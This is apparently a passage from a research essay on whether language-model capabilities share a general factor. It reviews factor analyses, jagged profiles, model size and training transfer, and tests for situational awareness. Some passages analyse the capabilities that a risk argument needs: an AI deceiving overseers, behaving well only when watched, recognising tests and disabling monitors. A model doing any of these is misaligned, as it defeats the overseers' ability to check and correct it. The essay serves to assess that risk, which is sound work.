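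One argument for the eight skills is that they are stable. When Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models at random, all eight factors reappeared, rotated by less than 14 degrees. With only six or seven factors, some skills merged or vanished. Using the eight skills, they could also predict a model's scores on the remaining tasks from its scores on 12, with little error. The skills also capture differences that a single rating does not show. Two models with almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, had quite different skill profiles.

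The eight skills fitted newer models less well. With factors estimated from 48 earlier models, the average squared error was 0.10 for those models and between 0.32 and 0.42 for newer ones. Maimon and colleagues interpret this as movement within the same set of skills. But the error would also rise if newer models had started to differ in ways that the eight skills don't cover.

### Four axes for people and models

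In 2026, researchers tried to add people to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts all models on one scale, and got contradictory results. Average people score almost 100% on VPCT, a test of intuitive physics in pictures, and 77% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, highly skilled people from other fields score 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Many models show the opposite pattern, and the best one scores about 95% on GPQA Diamond.

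No single scale can reproduce both results. In Epoch's formula every slope is positive, so whoever has the higher capability is predicted to score higher on every benchmark. If people rank above a model, they should beat it at graduate science, and if they rank below it, they should lose to it on picture puzzles.

The researchers' solution, from September 2026, gives each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. The expected score on a benchmark is

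score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here c is the score from guessing, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and the four positive loadings a₁ to a₄ determine how much each ability counts. Nine groups of people, from average people to committees of experts, enter the analysis as test-takers alongside the models. The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

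| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science, hazardous biology and chemistry, very hard mathematics | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks such as software engineering | About level with skilled people working outside their speciality |
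| Legacy question answering | Older reading and common-sense tests | Unknown, because nobody has run the newest models on them |

The science result partly reflects memory, because recall across a whole field helps on the benchmarks. Even people with a doctorate in the relevant subject scored only 43% on the hazardous chemistry questions.

To compare versions of the index, the researchers left out one score at a time, calculated the log probability that the fitted model gave it, and added up the results. The four-axis version scored about 1,000 higher than the one-axis version, with a standard error of 33, which is clear evidence that one axis is too few. The four-axis version also scored about 190 higher than the three-axis version.

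Some of that advantage comes from including people, though. The one-axis version had to fit both the people and the benchmarks that people find easy, a contradiction the extra axes were meant to remove. The margin of 1,000 therefore doesn't measure how much better four abilities explain the differences among models alone.

The data are also very sparse, with only 6% of the table filled and about six scores per test-taker on average. When the researchers fitted four axes without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes, so they added two assumptions about ordering. The first was that better-qualified people had to be at least as good as less-qualified people on every axis, and a committee at least as good as its members. The second was that new releases in a model family would improve on earlier ones, though the data could override this. The runs agreed on the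 axes only when the researchers used both assumptions. Both make the four fitted abilities rise together to some extent, so the fit is weak evidence of how strongly the real abilities correlate.

Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people an average of 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis and 0.7 units higher on fluid intelligence than the other six did. The best models surpassed average people on fluid intelligence only in those other six runs. Both solutions fit the scores equally well.

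### When a strong skill can make up for a weak one

The four-axis formula adds the abilities together before turning them into a score. Psychometricians call such a model compensatory, because a strong skill can make up for a weak one. Ruan and colleagues' formula is also compensatory. A non-compensatory model has a separate curve for each skill and multiplies the curves together, so a test-taker needs all the skills to score well.

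Take a task that depends equally on two skills and has a difficulty of zero. A specialist has abilities of 4 and −2, and an all-rounder has 1 and 1:

| | Compensatory: σ(θ₁ + θ₂) | Non-compensatory: σ(θ₁) × σ(θ₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist (4 and −2) | 88% | 12% |
| All-rounder (1 and 1) | 88% | 53% |

The compensatory formula gives both the same score because both total 2. The non-compensatory formula penalises the specialist heavily for the weak skill.

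The researchers who built the four-axis index tried a non-compensatory version, but it did not converge, meaning that repeated estimates never settled on an answer. They also tried a semi-compensatory version, which adds interactions between skills to the sum. It converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions.

This is weak evidence that benchmark tasks are compensatory. Non-compensatory models are harder to estimate, and six scores per test-taker may be too few. Many benchmarks also mix questions that need different skills, so their average scores can look compensatory even if each question strictly needs one particular skill. A plan to deceive overseers seems closer to the non-compensatory case, since an AI that does not know it is being watched will be caught however well it plans.

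### Jagged profiles

AI researchers often describe models as jagged, meaning far stronger on some tasks than on others that people find about equally hard. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, measured this against a human standard. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their ten domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which rests on a century of factor analyses of human test scores, and each domain is worth ten points:

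| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. On-the-spot reasoning, where the score rose from 0 to 7, includes planning and working out what others believe, so it is similar to two of the capability premises.

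The total is compensatory, because ten points for mathematics cancel out zero for memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises such averages for this and proposes a generalised mean instead:

M(p) = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of p give the weakest domains more influence. GPT-5 scores 57% at p = 1 and about 49% at p = 0.5. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and GPT-5 scores zero there and at all lower values because one of its domain scores is zero. Its average over a range of p is about 24%. How capable GPT-5 looks therefore depends heavily on whether its strengths can make up for its weaknesses, which varies by task.

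By late 2026 the best models still failed on some simple questions, though rarely. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and given several tries, they could solve at least one variant in every family. They averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

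So the models mostly had the ability but did not always use it. The gap between the share of problems a model solved at least once and the share it solved every time ranged from 8 percentage points for the most reliable of the 18 models to 80 for the least reliable.

Kelly and colleagues selected the questions for this kind of failure. Each family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, and reviewers had to agree that such a failure would look absurd. The exam is therefore good evidence that simple failures exist, but not of how common they are in ordinary use.

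Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. Vision also lags in other tests. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), people solved 96% of 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate regions in a picture, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 11%. Claude Fable 5, a leading model at reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%.

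Models' abilities show some structure even within vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides vision into 21 abilities. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra came first outright in 11 and tied for first in three more, so the strongest model was usually but not always the best at a particular skill. The models also shared some weaknesses. Before GPT-6-Astra was added, 62% of the counting questions were not solved by any model in any of three runs, compared with 16% of questions overall.

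### Whether profiles are becoming more even

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the standard deviation of the AGI scores across the ten domains rose slightly, from 2.7 to 3.1 points. But the total score doubled, so the standard deviation fell from about 100% to 55% of the average domain score. Two models from the same developer are too few to establish a trend.

The evidence for 2026 is less systematic. The writer Ethan Mollick tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch and called it "almost" AGI, which he defines as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining unevenness no longer consists of simple errors and is harder to describe. This is one experienced user's impression. Humanity's First Exam suggests that simple errors have become rare in the best models and are now concentrated in vision.

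General progress need not make a profile more even. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), tasks lie along a line and the AI knows the right answer at randomly scattered points. Between those points it has to guess from its neighbours, and the correct answers follow a rough, unpredictable path (Brownian motion). Its error is small near a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. For a task at distances a and b from the nearest known points on either side, the variance of the error is proportional to

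ab / (a + b)

This is 0.25 in the middle of a gap of length 1, and 1 in the middle of a gap of length 4. Doubling the number of known points halves both the average gap and the average error variance. But the gaps remain as unequal as before, so the worst errors are still the same multiple of the average. The AI would therefore fail less often but be just as hard for a user to predict.

Developers don't add knowledge at random. Once they find a weakness, they can train the model to correct it, and Hardy and colleagues found that further training can change a specific skill without raising the general factor. Such training should even out the model's profile on the tasks developers test, but it may do little for skills nobody has tested.

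### How models can be both jagged and highly correlated

Jagged profiles might seem to contradict the large general factor, but the two are compatible. Here are invented scores for three models on three skills that people find equally easy:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Counting objects in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 5 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| C | 90 | 80 | 15 |

Every pair of skills has a correlation of exactly 1, so the first principal component explains 100% of the variance. Yet each model's scores are extremely uneven across skills, and the gap between mathematics and counting widens from 45 points in the weakest model to 75 in the strongest.

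Correlations and factor analysis can't detect a weakness that all models share, because they compare models with each other on each skill. Factor analysis starts from standardised scores, which have each skill's average subtracted, so counting, with an average of 10, and mathematics, with an average of 70, both end up with an average of zero. Calling a model's profile jagged means comparing its skills with each other, which requires an outside standard, usually human performance, to determine which tasks ought to be equally hard.

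The four-axis index needed extra axes partly because it included people as well as models. The two groups have different strengths and weaknesses, so including people turned a weakness common to most models into a difference between test-takers. A study of models alone could have found one dominant factor in the same benchmarks.

If a plan needed all three skills in the table, every model would fail at it because of poor counting, however strongly the skills were correlated. One weak skill among those in the risk argument could likewise make a plan fail, even if a general factor makes them all improve together.

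### Abilities that no test samples

Burnell and colleagues warn that the results of any factor analysis depend on the tasks in it. HELM's designers meant to test many abilities, yet the tasks appeared to measure only three. Haznitrama and colleagues take their own single factor as evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that standard benchmarks largely measure the same thing. A large general factor may therefore partly reflect a narrow choice of tests.

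In the factor model x = Lf + e, each column of L contains the loadings of all the tests on one ability. If no test depends on an ability, its column contains only zeros, and the ability can take any value without changing any score. Two language models could therefore have identical results on every benchmark and still differ enormously in that ability.

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, tries to measure how much a set of benchmarks leaves out. The analysis starts from the effective number of dimensions, which for K benchmarks with eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_K is

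d = K² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_K²)

If the benchmarks are perfectly correlated, the first eigenvalue is K, the rest are zero, and d is 1. If they are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and d is K. For ten benchmarks with a correlation of 0.72 between every pair, d is about 1.8.

On 12 benchmarks, Wang found 2.1 effective dimensions across 295 models, but 4.8 among the top half. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the figure rose from 1.8 for all models to 3.9 for the top tenth. Some of this increase is due to range restriction, the fall in correlations when an analyst compares only models of similar ability. Noise then makes up a larger share of the remaining differences, which also raises the number of effective dimensions. Separate abilities probably matter more among leading models than the figures for whole leaderboards suggest, but we can't tell from these numbers how much more.

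Adding benchmarks reduces the uncertainty slowly. Wang proves that, for abilities the benchmarks sample, the worst-case error shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/(d − 1)), where m is the number of benchmarks and d is the number of effective dimensions. With five effective dimensions, halving the error takes 16 times as many benchmarks. For abilities that no benchmark samples, adding more benchmarks of the same kind doesn't help.

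Wang also split the 12 benchmarks at random into six visible and six hidden ones, 500 times. In 92% of the splits, the two halves had different models in first place. This is weaker evidence of separate abilities than it sounds, because the top models were so close together that small differences were enough to change the winner. On average, about two of the top five models on one half were also in the top five on the other. With well over a hundred models, there would have been almost no overlap if the halves were unrelated.

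The argument shows that a model could have a hidden weakness or strength, but not that this is likely. Wang calculates a 38% to 49% chance that the top two models would swap places if hidden abilities counted too. But the formula assumes that hidden abilities are independent of visible ones, which anyone who believes in a single general ability would reject. Existing benchmark scores can't settle the disagreement because they are consistent with both views, so finding out whether a skill follows the general factor requires testing that skill.

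## The view that the general factor reflects size, release date and developer effort

On almost every benchmark, large models beat small ones, recent models beat old ones, and models from wealthy companies beat models from hobbyists. Each of these differences makes benchmark scores correlate, though none is an ability. Some researchers therefore suspect that the general factor mostly reflects how big a model is, when it came out and how much work its developer put in.

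The cause of the general factor matters for predicting skills that nobody has tested. If size improves every skill, a bigger model should be better at those too. If developers have to work on each skill separately, the skills behind the risk premises improve together only to the extent that developers work on all of them. Developers have little commercial reason to work on a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, since few customers pay for that.

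### The same debate about human intelligence

In 1904 Spearman described the positive manifold and proposed that it was caused by a single general ability, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy. The first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in a set of human tests. Krakauer cites evidence that general factors from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, so the factor does not depend much on the choice of tests. But explanations other than a single general ability can also account for that agreement.

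Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that overlap in the abilities that tests draw on is enough to produce a general factor, even if those abilities are many, small and independent, as in the earlier example of a thousand abilities. A test that draws on more of them correlates more strongly with all the other tests, so it looks like a purer measure of general intelligence.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another mechanism in 2006, in which skills start out independent and help each other grow. Reading helps a child learn mathematics, for example, and mathematics helps with science. A stripped-down version has two skills, x₁ and x₂:

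x₁ = K₁ + m × x₂
x₂ = K₂ + m × x₁

K₁ and K₂ are the levels the two skills would reach alone, and m is how much each skill helps the other. Solving the equations gives x₁ proportional to K₁ + mK₂ and x₂ proportional to K₂ + mK₁. If K₁ and K₂ are independent and have equal variance across people, the two skills correlate at 2m/(1 + m²). When m = 0.5, the correlation is 0.80, even though the model contains no general ability.

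All three accounts can fit the same correlations, but they predict different effects from changing one ability. Raising Spearman's general ability would raise scores on every test. Practising one of Thomson's small abilities would raise scores only on the tests that use it. In the 2006 model, improving one skill would gradually improve the skills it supports. Psychologists can rarely run such experiments on people, but AI researchers can copy a model, train the copy on one skill and compare it with the original.

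### Causes peculiar to language models

Krakauer lists several sources of correlation that have no close equivalent in human testing. Models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so a model that absorbs more of it improves on many subjects at once. Developers design each model to improve on the last, which makes later models better than earlier ones at everything. They also work to raise their scores on the benchmarks people watch.

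Krakauer measured the effect of release date by fitting a straight line to the scores on each of five benchmarks over time. Date accounted for 47% of the variance in scores on a test of school arithmetic and 72% on a test of graduate-level science. If the two benchmarks had nothing else in common, these trends would make their scores correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or about 0.58.

With the trends subtracted, these two tests still correlated at 0.47, the lowest of the ten pairs. The average was 0.71, and the first component explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. Steady progress therefore explains only part of the general factor. Subtracting the date doesn't remove the effect of size, though, because developers often release small and large models at the same time.

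The choice of benchmarks also depends on the models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay about measuring AI progress, points out that researchers favour tests that separate today's best models from slightly better ones. In 2024, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Many new benchmarks around then covered mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, all of which reasoning models handle well. The essay estimates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. Adding such benchmarks gives the newest models' strengths more weight in the common scale, and can make general progress look faster than it is.

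The essay also explains why a general factor can work well within a population without being universal. Human brains resemble one another, as do language models, so one scale can summarise either group. If people took AI benchmarks and models took IQ tests, the common factor would be much weaker.

### Epoch's "deep" and "contingent" worlds

Developer effort is harder to measure than release date because companies rarely publish how much work they put into each skill. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* provides indirect evidence of it. The analysis uses the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, limited to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It fills in each missing score with an average from the five most similar models, then runs a PCA.

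The first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. Its share of the variance is lower than the 66% to 90% in other studies, perhaps because these benchmarks are more varied, with tests of office work, computer games and video alongside the usual questions. Filling in missing scores from similar models may also have added some correlation, so the figure is approximate.

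The second component was borderline significant under parallel analysis. It gave positive weights to tests of office work, computer use and playing the factory-building game *Factorio*, and negative weights to video, intuitive physics and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI, so the author named the component "Claudiness". These models date from 2024 and 2025, when Anthropic was concentrating on coding agents. Without a similar investment in advanced mathematics, its models were not exceptional at it.

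Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that could produce a large first component:

| | Deep world | Contingent world |
|---|---|---|
| What developers can improve | One underlying ability, which raises every score | Each skill separately, through unrelated work |
| Why scores rise together | Every task depends on the same ability | Customers want many skills, so developers work on all of them |
| Scores on an unusual new benchmark | In line with general scores | Largely unrelated to general scores, unless developers trained for it |
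| What continued progress requires | Raising the one ability | Paying for data and training for every skill |

The contingent world can produce strong correlations. Suppose that a model's score on each skill is the sum of its developer's overall effort and how much the developer favours that skill. If the variance of overall effort is three times that of the favouritism, any two skills will correlate at 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, which is about the average that Ilić and Gignac found. A skill that no developer worked on would not correlate with the others. If detecting tests or deceiving overseers were such a skill, a model's general score would not help predict it.

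Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, which seems right. It shows that a developer's priorities can push some skills ahead of others, but the component is small and barely distinguishable from noise. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which would make sense if each skill had to be trained separately. But they might do the same if training on one industry's tasks improved everything else. The most direct test would be an unusual benchmark that no model had trained for, but outsiders can't easily find one because they don't know what the models were trained on.

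### Whether the general factor stands in for size

Size is easier to study because developers publish the parameter counts of open models. Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which include detecting sarcasm, counting objects and keeping track of items as people swap them. In an ordinary factor analysis, the dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors jointly explained, and the second accounted for 16%. Kearns suspected that the dominant factor actually measured size.

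To test this, Kearns made two changes. One added a variable for size, the logarithm of the parameter count, that could influence the factors. The other replaced each score s with a transformed score, which, apart from constants that shift and stretch it, is

log((s − c) / (1 − s))

Here c is the score expected from guessing. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, and the transformation straightens it. On a task with two options, where c is 0.5, a rise from 75% to 80% becomes a rise of 0.41, and a rise from 90% to 95% becomes a rise of 0.81. With both changes, the dominant factor split into several smaller ones. Kearns concluded that the general factor had been an illusion created by size.

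Kearns also fitted a version with the transformed scores but no size variable, and its results undermine that conclusion:

| Scores | Size variable | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |

The factor splits in almost exactly the same way without the size variable, so the transformation seems to have caused the split. Including size improved the balance between fit and simplicity, which is a reason to keep it in the model but not a reason to think size explains the general factor away.

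Other results from the same data suggest that size is only part of the explanation. Size accounted for 47% of the variance in the dominant factor and only 25% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. When Kearns subtracted the score that size predicted on each subtask, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total variance. Most of what the subtasks had in common therefore remained. But parameter count is a crude measure of scale. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much text they trained on, and some of the remaining correlation could reflect that difference.

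The split into three factors is also compatible with a general ability. Kearns's method allows the factors to correlate, and they probably do, since all three rise with model size. A general factor could explain this correlation, but the analysis did not test for one. Hardy and colleagues analyzed individual answers from the same leaderboard and found a strong general factor that rises steadily with model size.

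A general ability can be real even if it correlates with model size. Muscle mass predicts how much people can lift, but strength is still a real property that helps with many tasks. If larger networks learn more general skills, size would be a cause of general ability, not a competing explanation for the general factor.

Kearns's three factors show that skills can all depend on size and still appear at different sizes. The first, which covers counting and simple formulas, rises with size among fairly small models. The second, which covers sarcasm and judgements about causes, rises at larger sizes. The third, which covers puzzles that require tracking changes over many steps, is mostly present in the largest models. The capability premises might follow the same pattern. Situational awareness and strategic planning could both improve with size, yet one could reach a dangerous level well before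 the other.

### Whether the general factor is getting weaker

If the general factor exists because every developer follows the same recipe, it should weaken when the recipes diverge. Krakauer argues that this has happened. In the earlier table of four-benchmark figures, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in the year to March 2024 to 64% after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived.

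The last figure comes from only four models, too few for parallel analysis. Even with seven models, Krakauer's shuffled data produced a first component of 64% or more about one time in twenty. A better comparison uses five benchmarks and two groups of seven models, one from the year to March 2024 and the other from the following six months. The first component fell from 92% in the earlier group to 77% in the later one. Both figures are far above what shuffled data would give, but seven models per group are too few to measure the drop precisely.

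Krakauer also subtracted the first component from each model's scores. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks then had negative correlations, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off, in which models gain one skill at the expense of another. But the first component is almost a plain average of the five standardised scores, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero. With five tests, this alone makes the average correlation about −1/4. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests two groups of skills beneath the general factor.

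Range restriction could also explain the decline. Suppose that a test correlates with general ability at r across all models, and an analyst then keeps only models of similar ability, so that the standard deviation of ability shrinks to a fraction u of its former value. If the noise in the test stays the same, the new correlation is

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

For r = 0.90 and u = 0.3, this is 0.27/√(0.19 + 0.073), or about 0.53.

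The effect on principal components is even larger. Two tests that each correlate with ability at 0.90 correlate with each other at 0.81. After the restriction, each correlates with ability at 0.53, so they correlate with each other at only 0.28. For ten such tests, the first component falls from 83% to 35% of the variance, even though the models have not become more specialised.

By the same arithmetic, the fall from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks would require the spread of ability to shrink to a little over half its earlier value, and the fall from 92% to 64% on four would require it to shrink to about 36%. Some shrinkage is likely. The earlier period includes Llama 2 70B, the weakest of the 19 models in Krakauer's main table, while two models from the last period, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, tied for the top score. Scores on older benchmarks were also approaching their maximum, which further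 reduces the differences between models. A falling first component therefore can't establish that developers specialised, though they may well have.

*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analyses 29 models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a newer and much harder test with expert-level questions across many subjects. A single general factor dominated. Once that factor was removed, questions from the same subject were hardly more correlated than questions from different subjects. But the exam measured the strongest models much less precisely than those of moderate ability. The engineering questions were the most informative about top models, but they made up only 4% of the exam. When tests measure the leading models poorly, low correlations among those models are weak evidence that their abilities have diverged.

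### Giving every model the same preparation

Correlations among finished models do not separate the effects of size, release date, training data and developer effort. An experiment can change one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argued that one family of models may seem better than another because its developer trained it more on tasks resembling the test. They proposed training every model further (fine-tuning it) on the same relevant examples before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

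Extra training that prepared the models equally strengthened the general factor. If uneven effort between developers created the factor, this training should have weakened it. Differences in preparation had instead been hiding part of it. The first component rose from 70% to 86% of the variance, and from 74% to 93% among Qwen models alone. Two benchmarks also agreed more often on which of two models was better, about 76% of the time before the extra training and about 88% afterwards.

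This is good evidence against the idea that developers' work on individual benchmarks explains the correlations, but it doesn't rule out size as the explanation. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a 200-fold difference, and the first component rose with the computing power used in their original training. Brief fine-tuning also can't equalise everything developers did earlier, such as choosing better text to train on. Finally, the result concerns what models can do after training for a task, and a model that could quickly learn to recognise tests might not recognise them yet.

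Developers have good reason to prepare for particular benchmarks. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that current benchmarks create a competition with no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies developers choose, at least one of them could do better by changing its own. If all models were fine-tuned equally before testing, there would, under mild conditions, be a single equilibrium in which the ranking reflects the models' underlying quality.

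### Training one skill and testing others

A more direct experiment is to train a model on one subject and test it on others. The model's size and original training data stay the same, so they can't explain any improvement. If the training raises a single general ability, scores should rise on every subject, but if the skills are separate, only the score on the trained subject should rise.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, on the same set of mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the copy learnt to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct. The researchers then tested both copies on twelve benchmarks. These are the average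 scores:

| Four tests of | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(Huan and colleagues give 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but their four scores average 51.0. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on shorter solutions, which improved mathematics much less.)

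Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every group of tests, as the single-ability view predicts. Programming rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, and graduate-level science from 42.6% to 57.7%. The largest gain was on a planning test, from 10.7% to 65.4%. Supervised fine-tuning produced about the same planning score, and the untrained model may have failed to answer in a usable form, so the gain may not reflect better planning ability, which would have been striking evidence for the risk argument. Without the planning test, the average for other reasoning rose by about ten points instead of 21.

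Supervised fine-tuning gave a similar gain in mathematics but cut the scores on tasks that need little reasoning by more than half. On a test of spotting invented facts, the score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. A score that low suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers rather than lost the underlying knowledge. Either way, a high mathematics score did not guarantee good performance elsewhere, which depended as much on the training method as on the subject of the training.

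Huan and colleagues found the same contrast among more than 20 published models that were strong at mathematics. Those trained with reinforcement learning usually improved on other tasks too, while those trained by imitation often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. They suggest that reinforcement learning transfers better because it changes the model less, keeping its internal activity and choice of words closer to the original.

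Transfer also depends on the subjects involved. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters in each of six domains. Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved readily even when the training came from a different domain, which the researchers attribute to how often these subjects appear in the models' earlier training. Selecting training problems by difficulty raised scores in the trained domain but reduced the benefit to other domains. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning is more domain-specific than earlier work had recognised. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also found that the benefit to other domains varied sharply with the training domain, and proposed choosing training problems partly by how much they help elsewhere.

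These results fit Thomson's overlapping abilities or mutual reinforcement better than either of Epoch's two extremes. Training in one domain often helps another, which a purely contingent world rules out. But the benefit is uneven, and if a single ability were behind it, it should appear in every domain.

The training may also not be creating much new ability. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separately varied the training questions and the source of the reward, which was either a verifier, which checks whether an answer is correct, or a reward model, which scores answers by learnt preferences. Training on ordinary chat questions with a reward model improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. Chat contains little mathematics, so the training was probably bringing out skills that the model already had. Each run took only the equivalent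 of 20 to 27 hours on a single graphics processor. Such experiments are better evidence of how a model uses its existing abilities than of whether those abilities grew together during its original training.

Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Open-ended conversation improved substantially only with a reward model, and it improved more when the training questions were open-ended. With a verifier, the gains levelled off regardless of the questions. Writing answers that a judge will like is closer than mathematics to the risk argument's premise about understanding overseers, and practice on problems with checkable answers improved this kind of writing only to a limited extent.

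## Whether self-knowledge and awareness of being tested follow general capability

The first capability premise requires situational awareness. Several groups have tested models for it directly, so we can check whether models with higher general scores also show more self-knowledge. Some kinds of self-knowledge seem to improve with general capability, while others have hardly improved.

### Four skills under one name

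Situational awareness covers at least four skills, and a system trying to deceive its overseers would have a different use for each:

- Knowing facts about itself, such as that it is a language model and has no body. Without this it could not reason about its own position.
- Predicting its own behaviour, including whether it will succeed at a task. A failed attempt to switch off a monitor would probably expose it, so it has to know which attempts are worth making.
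- Recognising its own output. This would help it tell text by another copy of itself from text by a person.
- Telling a test from real use. A system that behaves well only under observation has to know when people are observing it.

Laine, Chughtai and colleagues tested all four in 2024 with the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has seven categories of task. One question is whether the model needs three meals a day to live. In others, the model gets a piece of text and has to identify whether the text comes from a test or from ordinary use.

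General knowledge scores only partly predicted how well models did on the dataset. Assistant models did better on it than the base models they came from, but no better on general knowledge. Some self-knowledge therefore comes from assistant training, in which developers teach a model to describe itself as an AI, and doesn't require a more capable model.

### Fifteen functions in 18 models

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reused parts of that dataset in a broader benchmark of 14,381 questions. The questions cover 15 mental functions in four groups: metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. The benchmark defines situational awareness more broadly than usual, including causal reasoning and planning as well as telling tests from real use.

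The 18 models tested were released between March 2024 and August 2025, and their overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 scored highest, and smaller or older models mostly scored lowest, which suggests a link between these scores and general capability.

Li, Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that awareness is a distinct capability. They compared the overall score with results on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and with ratings on Chatbot Arena. Their main example is DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, which have almost identical Arena ratings but differ by 24.2 points in awareness. That number must be a mistake, because the best and worst of all 18 models are only 20.3 points apart. On the 11 functions that people were also tested on, the gap is 17.0 points. This is still large, but they picked the pair for its gap, and a correlation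 of about 0.6 between the two scores could easily produce one such pair.

The published scores on those 11 functions are more informative, because they show how the groups correlate across the 18 models. Only one self-awareness function is among the 11, a test of whether models know the limits of their knowledge:

| | Knowledge limits | Social | Situational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
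| Knowledge limits | | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Social | | | 0.61 |

The average correlation is 0.42, well below the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found for ordinary benchmarks. A single factor could still produce most of this pattern, with loadings of about 1.0 for social awareness, 0.74 for knowledge limits, 0.61 for situational awareness and about 0.3 for metacognition. These estimates are very rough because there are only 18 models. For example, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.61 is about 0.20 to 0.84.

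Even the 0.74 for knowledge limits may exaggerate self-knowledge. A model scores a point when it correctly predicts whether it can solve a hard question. A model that always says it can would get a score equal to its accuracy on the questions, so learning more science would raise its score without improving its self-knowledge.

Two functions got worse as the overall score rose, even though both are part of that score:

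- In meta-monitoring, the model solves a mathematics problem that contains irrelevant conditions, then lists the conditions it used.
- In self-image, the model answers questions such as its favourite ice cream flavour ten times in separate conversations, and scores well if it keeps giving the same answer.

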